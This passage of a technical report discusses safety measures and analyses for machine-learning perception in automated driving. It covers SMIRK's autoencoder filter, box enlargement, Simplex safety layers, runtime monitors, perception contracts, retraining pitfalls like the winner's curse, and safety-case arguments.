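The developers call the second and third steps a safety cage. The second step uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture and then rebuild it. It rebuilds pictures well only if they resemble its training data, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK cuts out the area around the detection, stretches it to a standard shape and compresses it to 1,024 numbers. It rejects the detection if the mean squared difference after rebuilding exceeds 0.004.

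Some of these details came from failed attempts. The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but a single object made too little difference to the result. They also found the check unreliable at close range and switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it in all later images.

They wanted such a strict filter because their hazard analysis identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for nothing (ghost braking). They rated a miss as more severe, but judged that the driver can still brake after a miss and can do nothing about sudden braking by the car. They therefore allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. The detector alone did not meet this limit.

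For training and testing, they used eight human figures from the simulator and five simple shapes, such as cones and pyramids, as objects that should not trigger the brakes. The detector and the autoencoder learned from three of the figures. The developers tested on two others, and engineers from another company then ran an independent test on the remaining three: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Within 80 metres, the results were:

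| Test | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test, detector alone | 444 | 173 |
| Developers' test, with the autoencoder | 13 | 193 |
| Independent test, detector alone | 330 | 210 |
| Independent test, with the autoencoder | 23 | 2,972 |

In the developers' test, the filter removed 431 false detections and added only 20 misses. In the independent test, it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, about nine for each false detection removed. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. He differs from the three figures in the training data, so the autoencoder sometimes treated him as it would a pyramid. A filter of this kind cannot distinguish a harmless unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar sort of person.

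The developers conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. Within 50 metres it missed pedestrians in 3.2 per cent of images, below the limit of 7 per cent. But the conclusion is doubtful for the persistence requirement, which as written allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 per cent of sequences of five images. With the filter, 2.3 per cent of sequences contained more than one miss, compared with 0.13 per cent without it. The published results compare the 2.3 per cent with a limit of 3 per cent.

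The sequences also show that the misses came in runs. If they had been independent, only about 0.4 per cent of the sequences would have contained two or more. A persistence filter would therefore have recovered few of these pedestrians.

Tests of the whole system looked better. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in all but two, in which the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked for a shape. However, the construction worker appeared in only four of the 25 scenarios, too few to rule out a problem that affects less than 4 per cent of the images of him.

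### Enlarging boxes that are too small

Some of the "false detections" in these tests were real pedestrians with badly fitting boxes. SMIRK's testers, like most others, counted a box as correct only if its intersection over union (IoU) with the labelled box was at least 0.5. The IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, argue that IoU can give the less safe of two detections the higher score. Suppose the labelled box around a person is 60 pixels wide and 170 high. A detected box of the same height that covers only 45 of the 60 pixels has an IoU of 0.75, but leaves part of the person outside. A box of 120 by 200 pixels that contains the whole person has an IoU of only 0.43. If the car's planning software treats everything outside the box as free road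 and keeps no extra distance, the first box could lead to a collision and the second could not. Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if its box completely contains the labelled one.

Their remedy is a post-processor, a step that runs after the detector's usual clean-up of overlapping boxes. Its makers configure it once, after training:

1. For every detected box in the training images that doesn't cover its label, they calculate how much wider and taller it would have to be.
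2. They take the largest factor for the width and the largest for the height. In the published example, three boxes need widths of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 times the original and heights of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0 times.
3. In operation, the post-processor enlarges every box by these factors, here 1.9 and 1.2.

Enlarging the boxes needs no retraining, and anyone can see what it does. It also makes the car more cautious about people who are in no danger. A box representing a width of 0.6 metres would grow to represent 1.14 metres, adding 27 centimetres on each side. Someone standing 20 centimetres outside the car's path would appear to be in it, and the car might brake. Because the method uses the largest factor, one badly drawn box in the training images can set the margin for every person detected.

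Cheng and colleagues also tried to prove that the step works. They argued that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the ODD because the boxes cover all the labels in the training images and those images faithfully represent the ODD. When they translated this argument into formal logic for a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, the conclusion didn't follow, because they had left out the condition that the labels themselves must cover the pedestrians. If an annotator cuts off an outstretched arm, a box can cover the label and still miss the arm. SMIRK's data requirements do include this condition and also limit how much larger than the person a labelled box may be.

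The proof succeeds once the missing claim and a simple rule about containment are added. But it assumes that whatever holds for the detector on all the training images also holds on every image in the ODD, which Cheng and colleagues call an extremely strong assumption. It is unlikely to be true of a neural network, which usually performs better on the images it learned from. The makers of the invented car would do better to measure the factors on separate images and add a margin.

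The post-processor does not protect a pedestrian who has no box. It would have enlarged the woman's box as soon as her score rose above 0.5, but by then the car was too close to stop.

### Pairing the detector with one that engineers can verify

A car needs a second source of information to catch obstacles that its learned software misses completely. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) places a simpler safety layer beside that software. The layer groups lidar points into obstacles by geometry, without machine learning and without trying to recognise what the obstacles are. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle at distance *x* that is at least *kx* + *b* high, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be for detection to be guaranteed. From this guarantee, they calculate the highest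 speed at which the car can always stop in time.

In an earlier version, Perception Simplex, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop if the learned software fails to detect an obstacle that the layer classifies as critical. But the layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may also stop the car for a vehicle parked beside its lane. Synergistic Simplex adds two connections to reduce such stops.

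The first lets the safety layer use the lanes detected by the learned software. The safety layer still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away. Designers normally keep unverified outputs out of a safety layer, but Bansal and colleagues prove that this one preserves the original guarantee against missed obstacles, as long as lane detection works and does not depend on obstacle detection. They do not let the safety layer use any earlier processing step that feeds the learned obstacle detector, because one fault there could mislead both layers.

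The second connection runs the other way. Before braking, the safety layer sends the learned software the obstacle's location so that the software can plan a route around it. If the new plan is unsafe, the car brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the first connection in the driving simulator CARLA. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned software's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. Each system had ten runs in each situation:

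| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, first connection only | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both safety designs prevented every collision, and the lane information avoided most unnecessary stops. With an obstacle in the car's own lane, neither design completed a route, because each run ended when the car stopped. The second connection addresses this problem. The driving software in CARLA couldn't accept new constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested this connection in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. They haven't yet tested both connections in one system.

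The guarantee depends on lane detection more than the argument for it suggests. Bansal and colleagues compare correct lane detection to working brakes, which any safety design has to assume. But low sun doesn't make brakes fail, whereas glare or darkness could affect lane and obstacle detection at once, because both came from the same model and sensors in their test. Suppose a lane error alone leads to an accident 10 per cent of the time, an uncorrected missed obstacle does so 90 per cent of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, their formulas give an accident probability of 91 per cent for the learned software alone, 10 per cent for Perception Simplex and about 50 per cent for Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept the extra risk of Synergistic Simplex in exchange for fewer stops, and exclude this case from the guarantees of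 both designs.

The proofs also assume that obstacles are stationary, although they still hold for obstacles moving away from the car. They therefore suit a motorway with separated carriageways better than a city street. A safety layer of this kind might well detect a pedestrian stepping off the kerb at dusk, since lidar doesn't need daylight, but the guarantee wouldn't apply because the pedestrian is moving into the car's path.

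## Runtime monitors, retraining and other cases on the border

Suppose the makers of the invented car train a second network to predict, from each camera image, whether the pedestrian detector is making a mistake, and install it in the car. This runtime monitor is a learned model that analyses an ML component, as in ML-for-safety, but it also runs in the car, like the score correction, which is an example of safety-of-ML. The three tests are whether the work produces knowledge or changed behaviour, who uses the product, and whether the car would behave differently without it. We can't use them to classify the monitor until the makers decide what an alarm does.

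### Logging, warning and intervening

If the car only stores the image and the alarm for engineers to examine later, the monitor is an analysis tool, because it doesn't change which people the car brakes for. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes storing images on the road, labelling them later and retraining on them as a common strategy in industry, and notes that this doesn't make the system safer straight away.

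If an alarm makes the car slow down, the monitor is a safety measure. The network and its weights can be the same whether or not the alarm slows the car, so a software update that connects the alarm to the brakes would change the monitor's role.

A warning light on the dashboard is harder to classify, because it doesn't change the software and engineers don't use it. It still belongs with safety-of-ML, because that term covers the system around the component, which includes the driver responsible for braking. The light gives a driver who is looking at the navigation screen another reason to look up.

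According to the survey, most research on monitors does not investigate what the system should do after the monitor raises an alarm. Handing control to a person is dangerous when there is little time, and emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway. Other options are to clean up the image, for example by removing haze, or to switch to a backup sensor.

The accident at dusk shows how much the reaction to an alarm matters. At 50 km/h, an alarm 30 metres before the woman gives the driver about two seconds, which is very little for someone who isn't watching the road. Rejecting the detector's output would not help either, because the car had already discarded her box. A better reaction might be to lower the braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 while the alarm lasts, though the car would then brake for shadows more often.

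### What a monitor can examine

The survey distinguishes networks that developers train to report their own uncertainty from separate monitors, which can examine four things:

- **The input.** The monitor looks for unusual images, such as very dark ones. It needs no access to the detector, but it also can't take account of which images this particular detector handles well.
- **Internal values.** The monitor compares the numbers inside the network with those it produced on familiar images. Researchers have not agreed on which layers to examine.
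- **The output.** A pedestrian who keeps appearing and disappearing in successive images suggests an error.
- **Other sensors.** Lidar can reveal an obstacle where the detector reports a free road.

Developers often test monitors on how well they recognise images that differ from the training data. The survey argues for testing how well they catch the detector's errors instead, because a detector can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

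*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures for this. In the simplest case, each is a share of all images. Safety gain is the share that the component gets wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that the component gets wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that the component gets right and the monitor rejects.

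### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied these measures to a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways not in the training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that fitted it poorly.

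The first monitor uses fixed rules to check the aircraft's position and attitude against the operational design domain (ODD). The second measures four properties of the image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejects values that would be extreme for the training images. The third rejects detections whose values in the network's last layer differ too much from those of correct detections in training. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

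| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together the monitors rejected nearly half of the errors, but they also rejected about 690 images that the network got right. If a program rejected images at random, 20 per cent of its rejections would be errors, so the first two monitors were hardly better than chance at finding them. The network was wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that all three monitors accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor.

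This is a slightly unfair way to judge the first monitor, which is meant to enforce the operating conditions whether or not the network is right. The second is meant for disturbed images, so Dario and colleagues also tested it with artificial fog, blur and noise. It rejected almost every image with Gaussian noise, even at the weakest of three strengths. No error got through, but the network had been right on 68 per cent of those images. Medium-strength frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, to 39 per cent, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it had without the blur and caught fewer errors than rejecting the same number at random would have.

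Dario and colleagues conclude that monitored systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use. For the invented car, which processes 20 images a second, even the third monitor's availability cost would mean wrongly rejecting more than one image per second. The third monitor also examines the values behind each detection, so it would have little data to use when the detector misses a person completely.

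Safety gain also assumes that rejecting a wrong output removes the danger. Pilots who can see the runway clearly can ignore a rejected image and land by eye, but the invented car still has to react to the person in front of it. Its makers would therefore have to test the monitor and the reaction together, in a simulator or on a track.

### One model in both roles

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* presents a model that relates weather, brightness and other attributes to a detector's errors. The model can be used both during development and in the car. It sorted the training examples into ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One of the two represents clear nights on city streets with a particular combination of low brightness and contrast. An engineer can use the groups to write a narrower ODD that excludes such conditions. Up to this point the model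 is a tool of analysis, but the narrower ODD becomes a safety measure once the car is prevented from operating outside it.

The same model can then run in the car and flag conditions in which the detector is likely to miss something. In a test inside the narrower ODD, it flagged only about 3 per cent of the images. It caught about 4 per cent of the images with a missed object and none of the misses that the paper counts as hazardous. There were only about 11 hazardous misses, so this is weak evidence against the monitor. But the paper claims that the monitor improves safety without making the system less available, and the test supports only the part about availability. The groups may still help an engineer decide what to exclude or test, even if the model is of little use as a monitor.

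Calibration can likewise be analysis or a safety measure. Measuring the calibration error is analysis, although it isn't ML-for-safety if a program only counts boxes. Rescaling the scores is a safety measure. A fitted temperature of 2 can be used for both, because in a report it indicates that the detector's scores are too extreme, and applying it in the car makes them less extreme.

### A bound on what perception can get wrong

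A **perception contract** is a bound, usually learned from data, on the errors of a perception component. For each true situation *x*, such as a car 30 metres ahead, it gives a set M(*x*) of outputs the component might produce, perhaps distances from 26 to 37 metres. The component's real output must always lie in M(*x*), which researchers call conformance, and the vehicle must stay safe whichever output in M(*x*) its controller receives.

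If both conditions hold, engineers can prove that the vehicle is safe without a full specification of the neural network. Researchers have used such contracts to verify a lane-keeping system and the automated landing of a drone. This is analysis because it produces a claim about the system and doesn't change the vehicle's software.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the same idea while the vehicle is driving. The true situation is then unknown, so they turn the contract round. For an output *y*, they need every situation that could have produced it:

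M<sup>−1</sup>(*y*) = {*x* : *y* ∈ M(*x*)}

The controller then assumes the most dangerous of these situations is the true one. If perception reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anything from 24 to 33 metres, the vehicle drives as if the car were 24 metres ahead. Used this way, the bound is a safety measure, since removing it would change how the vehicle drives.

Miao and colleagues learned the reversed bound directly from about 5,000 pairs of true situations and perception outputs, collected in three hours of simulated driving. Their model is a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary randomly each time it runs. They run it repeatedly on one perception output and use the spread of answers as the set of possible situations.

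They tested the correction on a simulated car that follows another one along a lane, in 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 drives were safe. With the real perception software, only the 9 drives in clear weather were safe, and in the other 45 the car left its lane or hit the car ahead. The correction made 33 of those 45 drives safe and kept the 9 clear-weather drives safe. Those 33 drives took on average 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception, so the correction made them safe without slowing the car much.

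A theorem guarantees safety if the learned bound always contains the true situation. On new data, the bound did so only 91.2 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to violations of the bound, which they found in the logs of those drives. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the successful drives probably contained violations too. At a violation rate of 8.8 per cent, the probability of at least one violation in 50 independent moments is 99 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller. The correction made all 15 unsafe drives safe with one controller, but only 6 of 15 with another.

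The makers of the invented car would also have to deal with missed pedestrians. The detector's output is empty when the street is empty, but also when it misses a woman in a dark coat. A bound that covered such misses would have to allow for a person ahead whenever the output was empty, so the car could never drive off. The makers would need to limit how long a miss can last, or add another sensor.

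### Retraining on a weak slice

When the makers retrain the detector on images of people partly hidden at dusk, the search that found this slice is still analysis, and the retraining is a safety measure. The two steps are harder to separate when one program does both. In the bicycle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model scored how well each training image matched the description "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and the scores set each image's weight in retraining.

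The description is still a claim that an engineer can check, so that part is analysis. If a program generated the weights and nobody looked at what they represented, the whole procedure would be a training method, and so safety-of-ML. The makers would have a different detector but no statement of what had been wrong with the old one.

Retraining also creates a problem of evidence. Suppose the makers divide their test images into 100 slices of 100 images each, and the detector's true error rate is 5 per cent in every slice. No slice is weaker than the others, but the number of errors in each varies by chance. By the same calculation as for the misses on wet roads, a given slice has a 1.1 per cent chance of 11 or more errors. The chance that at least one of the 100 slices has that many is therefore 1 − 0.989<sup>100</sup>, or roughly two in three, and the worst slice's measured error rate is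 about 11 per cent on average.

The makers now retrain the detector on images like those in the worst slice and test it on 100 new ones. Even if retraining has no effect, they should expect an error rate of 5 per cent, and there is a 99 per cent probability that they will find fewer than the 11 errors they found the first time. At the expected rate, they would report that they had more than halved the error rate, although the detector had not improved.

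Medical researchers have the same problem when they search a trial for patients who respond unusually well or badly to a drug. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) calls it the winner's curse. When a group is chosen for its extreme result, the true effect in that group is, on average, less extreme. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for how the group was chosen, so it contains the true effect less often than it should.

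Real weaknesses look worse than they are for the same reason, though the effect is smaller in large slices. With 400 images per slice instead of 100, the worst of 100 equally good slices would show an error rate of about 8 per cent. The miss rate of 20 per cent among 400 people partly hidden at dusk is far above that, so chance can't explain it. Clustering can exaggerate weaknesses further if the algorithm uses the errors to form the groups, as with the pedestrians carrying umbrellas.

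### An improvement without a targeted repair

A comparison by Yan and colleagues shows why retraining needs a control. Experts used the team's tool, VISLIX, to pick eight slices of data on which a person detector performed poorly. The team then trained the detector for one more round on images that matched the slices' descriptions. Average precision (the share of detections that were correct) in the eight slices rose from 48 to 57 per cent.

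For comparison, they also trained the detector for another round on the original training images, without targeting anything. Precision still rose in six of the eight slices, and the average reached 52 per cent, while precision over the whole test set stayed at 61 per cent. So more than a third of the apparent gain came without any repair. Part of this may be a selection effect, because the slices were picked for their many errors. The untargeted detector found slightly fewer people in these slices, so it may also have become more cautious.

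The targeted training raised the average share of people detected in the slices from 72 to 78 per cent, whereas the untargeted training slightly lowered it. But Yan and colleagues used the same validation images to find the slices and to measure the improvement, so the result is weak evidence of how large the gain would be on new images.

### Separate data for finding, fixing and confirming

The remedy is to use different images for each step. For the invented car, the makers could proceed like this:

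1. They search one set of images for weak slices and write down a description of each candidate.
2. They collect other images that fit the description and retrain the detector on them.
3. They run both the old and the new detector on a third set, which nobody has used for searching or training.

Testing the old detector again in the last step takes almost no extra work and removes the winner's curse from the comparison. For the slice that had looked bad only by chance, both detectors would have an error rate of about 5 per cent, and the makers would learn that there was nothing to repair. For people partly hidden at dusk, the old detector might miss 78 of 400 new pedestrians and the new one 32, so the makers could report a real fall in the error rate, from about 20 to 8 per cent.

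*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) makes a similar separation part of the development process. Developers get one dataset for building the model and another for their own tests. A third, for verification, stays hidden from them until they consider the model ready for release, and the people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail. AMLAS explains that this dataset is hidden because developers who have an image the model fails on can find a model that gets that image right but still fails on others of the same kind.

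The sets also have to contain substantially different images. Dario and colleagues divided their training and validation images by runway, because images of the same runway are so similar that a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. For the makers of the invented car, this means dividing by drive, or better, by street and evening. Otherwise one frame showing the woman in the dark coat could be in the training set and the next frame in the confirmation set.

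Splitting the data leaves less of it for each step, as Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) show in *Measurement Under Selection* with a language model that had to find codes in documents. They used half of 160 questions to look for properties associated with a higher or lower error rate, and the other half to check them. Six properties passed the check. The three largest differences in error rate shrank by 10 to 19 percentage points in the second half, as expected from the winner's curse, while the three smaller ones grew. Five of the six properties concern questions that need a long chain of lookups, so they point to one common pattern rather than five separate weaknesses.

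In simulations with 80 questions in each half, the method of Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points only 9 per cent of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the method to confirm it in four out of five simulations. If the makers split a small set of dusk images in two, they may fail to confirm a real weakness, so they should collect more images before dropping an unconfirmed weakness from their list.

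A confirmation set also becomes weaker evidence once its results are used to change or choose a detector. If the new detector fails on the set and the makers retrain in response, they have used the set for development, and a pass on the second attempt proves less. The same happens if they train twenty versions and choose the one that scores best, because its score is probably partly luck. They would need images from new drives to find out how good that version is.

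## What each kind of work adds to a safety case

Suppose the makers of the invented car have retrained the detector and tested it on new drives. It missed 32 of 400 people partly hidden at dusk, compared with 78 for the old detector. The makers still need a safety case to show that the whole car is acceptably safe. Some of the safety case's claims depend on what they learned about the detector, and others on what they changed in the car.

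### An argument for the invented car

The makers first have to decide what "acceptably safe" means. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, suggest comparing the system with human performance or with a system that uses no machine learning. Suppose the makers do this and arrive at a limit: when a pedestrian steps into the car's path inside its operational design domain (ODD), the car may fail to brake in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters. Their argument could then have five claims:

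| Claim | Kind of work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements state correctly whom the detector must find and how many misses the car can tolerate | Analysis | Hazard analysis, braking calculations |
| 2. The makers have listed every weakness they know of, and a requirement covers each one | Analysis | Slice searches, tests of triggering conditions, links to hazards |
| 3. The search was good enough to find any other serious weakness | Analysis | Tests of the search itself |
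| 4. The makers have reduced each listed weakness to a tolerable level | Measure | Old and new detector compared on new drives |
| 5. The rest of the car catches enough of the remaining errors | Measure | Tests of filters, radar and brakes together |

ML-for-safety contributes mostly to the second and third claims. The first depends largely on calculation and judgement.

For the last two claims, the makers test whole encounters instead of single images. Suppose people partly hidden at dusk make up 4 per cent of encounters. The retrained detector misses them for too long in 3 per cent of cases, and everyone else in 0.1 per cent. With the camera alone, the car would fail in

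0.04 × 3% + 0.96 × 0.1% ≈ 0.22%

of encounters, or 2.2 per 1,000, which is more than twice the limit. The makers therefore add a radar, which brakes in three quarters of the encounters in which the camera fails. That leaves 0.54 failures per 1,000. The radar would not have been enough by itself. If the old detector failed in 10 per cent of the dusk encounters, the car with the radar would still have failed in 1.24 of 1,000.

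The difference between 0.54 and 1 is the margin for weaknesses that the test drives didn't reveal. Suppose nobody with a pushchair appeared in the tests, but they make up 1 per cent of encounters on the road, and the car fails in 5 per cent of these. That adds about 0.5 failures per 1,000 encounters, which uses up the margin. The third claim has to rule out problems of this size.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* is the closest published precedent. It follows the AMLAS guidance, which calls for 34 pieces of evidence, and even a simulated car on an empty country road required a long document. The developers also divided their test images into slices. In the independent test, the detector found 98 per cent of all pedestrians but only 84 per cent of those partly hidden, and the added filter lowered detection of partly hidden pedestrians to 78 per cent.

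The developers satisfied the first half of the second claim by recording this weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour. It is less clear that they satisfied the second half. They set a limit of 7 per cent for misses within 50 metres, averaged over all pedestrians. They also checked this limit separately for children, whom they called the most troublesome slice, and the detector passed. But with the filter it missed 22 per cent of partly hidden people, compared with 6 per cent of children, and the published results include no separate check for partly hidden people.

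### Doubts about context, evidence and inference

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, examine where arguments like this one are weakest. They adopt an earlier proposal to question three things separately, which for the invented car might be:

- **Context.** Have the makers described the ODD correctly, and have they defined what counts as a pedestrian? Someone on a kick scooter may fall outside the definition.
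- **Evidence.** Do the 400 people in the dusk test have correct labels, and do they resemble the people whom the car will meet?
- **Inference.** Does the conclusion follow? The makers could repair every weakness on their list and still have an unsafe car because the list is too short.

Burton and Herd grade such doubts on a four-level scale. The first two levels concern chance and can be expressed in numbers, such as a confidence interval. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete and relevant, and the fourth whether anyone understands the situation well enough to judge. For the dusk test, 32 misses among 400 people give a miss rate of 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 6 to 11 per cent if the cases are independent. The interval answers the doubts about chance, but if the makers took all 400 pictures in a dry October, it doesn't apply to dusk in the rain.

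SMIRK's filter, which wrongly rejected many images of a construction worker, shows that a precise estimate can be far from the truth. In the developers' own test, the filtered detector missed pedestrians in 0.18 per cent of the images within 80 metres. If the images had been statistically independent, the interval around that rate would have been about 0.16 to 0.21 per cent. In the independent test, the rate was 1.88 per cent, about ten times as high. More images of the pedestrian figures in the developers' test would have narrowed the interval around the wrong rate.

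Burton and Herd expected this problem. In their analysis of a pedestrian detector, they note that it is hard to show how well such a filter works, because unfamiliar inputs are rare and difficult to define. They suggest three ways to strengthen the argument. The makers can require the car to detect all obstacles, human or not, which avoids having to define a pedestrian. They can also restrict the conditions in which the car operates, and keep collecting observations once it is on the road. Burton and Herd reason from principles and report no experiment, so it remains open how much confidence each step adds. But their main conclusion, that the argument cannot rest on numbers alone, is hard to dispute, because no quantity of test images can establish that the makers defined "pedestrian" correctly.

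### A found weakness and an empty search

The second and third claims both come from searching for weaknesses, but the strength of their evidence differs greatly. If an analysing model's output indicates that the detector misses people with pushchairs, the makers can photograph more people with pushchairs and count the misses. This test works equally well whether the idea came from a slice search, a language model or a customer's complaint. If the idea was wrong, the makers will find out from the new pictures, and an engineer will have lost a few days.

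If the model finds no further weakness, the makers have nothing to photograph. Either the detector has no other serious weakness, or it has one that the search wasn't good enough to find, so the result is only as reliable as the search.

A simple calculation shows how much the quality of the search matters. Suppose the number of serious weaknesses in detectors of this kind follows a Poisson distribution with an average of three. If the search has a 90 per cent chance of finding each weakness, it leaves 0.3 on average, and there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one remains. If it has only a 50 per cent chance of finding each, it leaves 1.5 on average, and the chance that at least one remains rises to 78 per cent. Under these assumptions, the number of weaknesses found makes no difference to the number left, so a search that finds none leaves as many, on average, as an equally good search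 that finds six.

SMIRK's tests for needless braking also ended in a null result, as the car didn't brake in any of 26 runs towards an object that wasn't a pedestrian. Even if the objects had been a random sample of what cars meet on the road, 26 runs without an error would be compatible with an error rate of up to 11 per cent. The sample was far from random, since all the objects were simple shapes. As the developers point out, nothing appears in their simulator unless they put it there, so the runs provide no evidence about how the car would respond to dogs or litter bins.

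Makers can also limit the effect of unknown weaknesses without finding them. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many faults as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. Slice discovery is a form of debug testing. For assessment testing, testers need an **operational profile**, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use, so that they can draw tests in the same proportions. Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that a classifier misclassifies a random input from this profile, taking into account how well it copes with small changes to the input.

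If the makers of the invented car ran 3,000 representative encounters without a failure, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that the car fails in fewer than 1 of 1,000. This result would cover weaknesses that nobody has listed, in proportion to how often they cause failures. But a car that really fails in 0.54 of every 1,000 encounters would pass this test only about one time in five, so the makers would probably need a larger test that allows a few failures. They would also have to stage the encounters, and can't be sure that these would represent real ones. Winther and Fredriksen cite work from 1993 that found testing alone infeasible for much stricter targets. The makers need to search for failures as well as sample encounters at random, because a search can find a rare weakness that a random sample would probably miss.

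### How an analysing model can mislead

The simplest failure is to miss a weakness. The attribute may not be on the list, the test set may contain too few examples, or the search may exclude small groups, as SliceLine did with the 50 crouching pedestrians.

Blind spots that the analysing model shares with the component under test are harder to notice. Suppose the makers had used a model to label people partly hidden at dusk before they retrained the detector. There were 400 of these people, and the detector found 320 and missed 80. The labelling model recognises 60 per cent of them, or 240. If its mistakes were unrelated to the detector's, those 240 would include 48 misses, and the measured miss rate would still be 20 per cent. But a person who is hard for one network to recognise is often hard for another. If the model recognises 216 of the people the detector found and only 24 of those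 it missed, the measured miss rate is 24 out of 240, or 10 per cent, which is half the true rate.

The problem is worse if the makers also use a larger network to draw the reference boxes. If both networks fail to detect a woman, the test doesn't count a miss, because she has no reference box.

The tool can also contain ordinary software errors. For example, a script might skip every image it can't open, and one test car might have stored its night images in a different format. The search would run normally and produce a plausible report that leaves out those night images. An engineer who compares the number of images before and after each step would notice the error, but this check wouldn't reveal a shared blind spot.

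### Planted weaknesses, second analysers and human inspection

The makers can measure how much an analyser misses by planting weaknesses and counting how many it finds. The quickest way is to edit the detector's recorded results, for example by deleting a third of its detections of people with umbrellas, and then run the search on the edited results. Training a detector on images without umbrellas is slower but more realistic.

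Suppose the analyser finds 45 of 50 planted weaknesses. Its detection rate is 90 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 per cent. If the detector has three serious weaknesses on average, the chance that at least one remains after the search is between about 9 and 48 per cent. If the analyser found 450 of 500 instead, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to about 87 to 92 per cent.

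The interval holds only for weaknesses like the planted ones. If the engineers chose them from the list of attributes that the analyser searches, the result doesn't apply to weaknesses outside the list. The average detection rate can also mislead, as it did for the detector itself. If 40 of the 50 weaknesses affected large groups and the analyser found them all, but it found only 5 of the 10 that affected small groups, its detection rate for small groups would be 50 per cent, with an interval of 19 to 81 per cent. The makers should report the rate by type and size of weakness. They should also have someone who doesn't know the analyser's list choose what to plant, and include real weaknesses from earlier detectors.

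A second analyser helps if it finds weaknesses that the first misses. Suppose the first misses 5 of the 50 planted weaknesses and the second misses 6. If their misses were independent, they would share 0.6 misses on average (5 × 6/50). If they share 4, the second analyser adds only one weakness to the 45 that the first found. This could easily happen if both use CLIP to process the images. A search based on lidar or on drivers' reports would probably add more.

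Comparing the findings of two analysers also gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed, by a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the first finds 12 real weaknesses, the second finds 10, and 8 are the same. The second found 8 of the first one's 12, or two thirds, so its own 10 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be 15. Together they found 14, so about one is missing. But the estimate assumes that the two work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If there are ten more that neither analyser can detect, the estimate is still 15, so it is better to treat it as a minimum.

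People can inspect the misses that belong to no known slice. If an engineer looks at 200 of these, chosen at random, and none involves a crouching person, crouching people probably account for less than 1.5 per cent of them. The engineer can also notice a pattern that nobody has listed. But people miss patterns too, and the students in the study by Johnson and colleagues often saw patterns that weren't real. Seeing a false pattern does little harm here, because the makers will test any suggested pattern on new images.

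### Tool qualification under ISO 26262

Carmakers already have a procedure for deciding how far to trust a software tool, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support for ISO 26262 Tool Qualification* explains. Engineers first ask whether the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, as most tools could. They then rate how confident they are that someone would prevent or catch the tool's mistake. The two answers determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification, while levels 2 and 3 require further evidence that the tool works.

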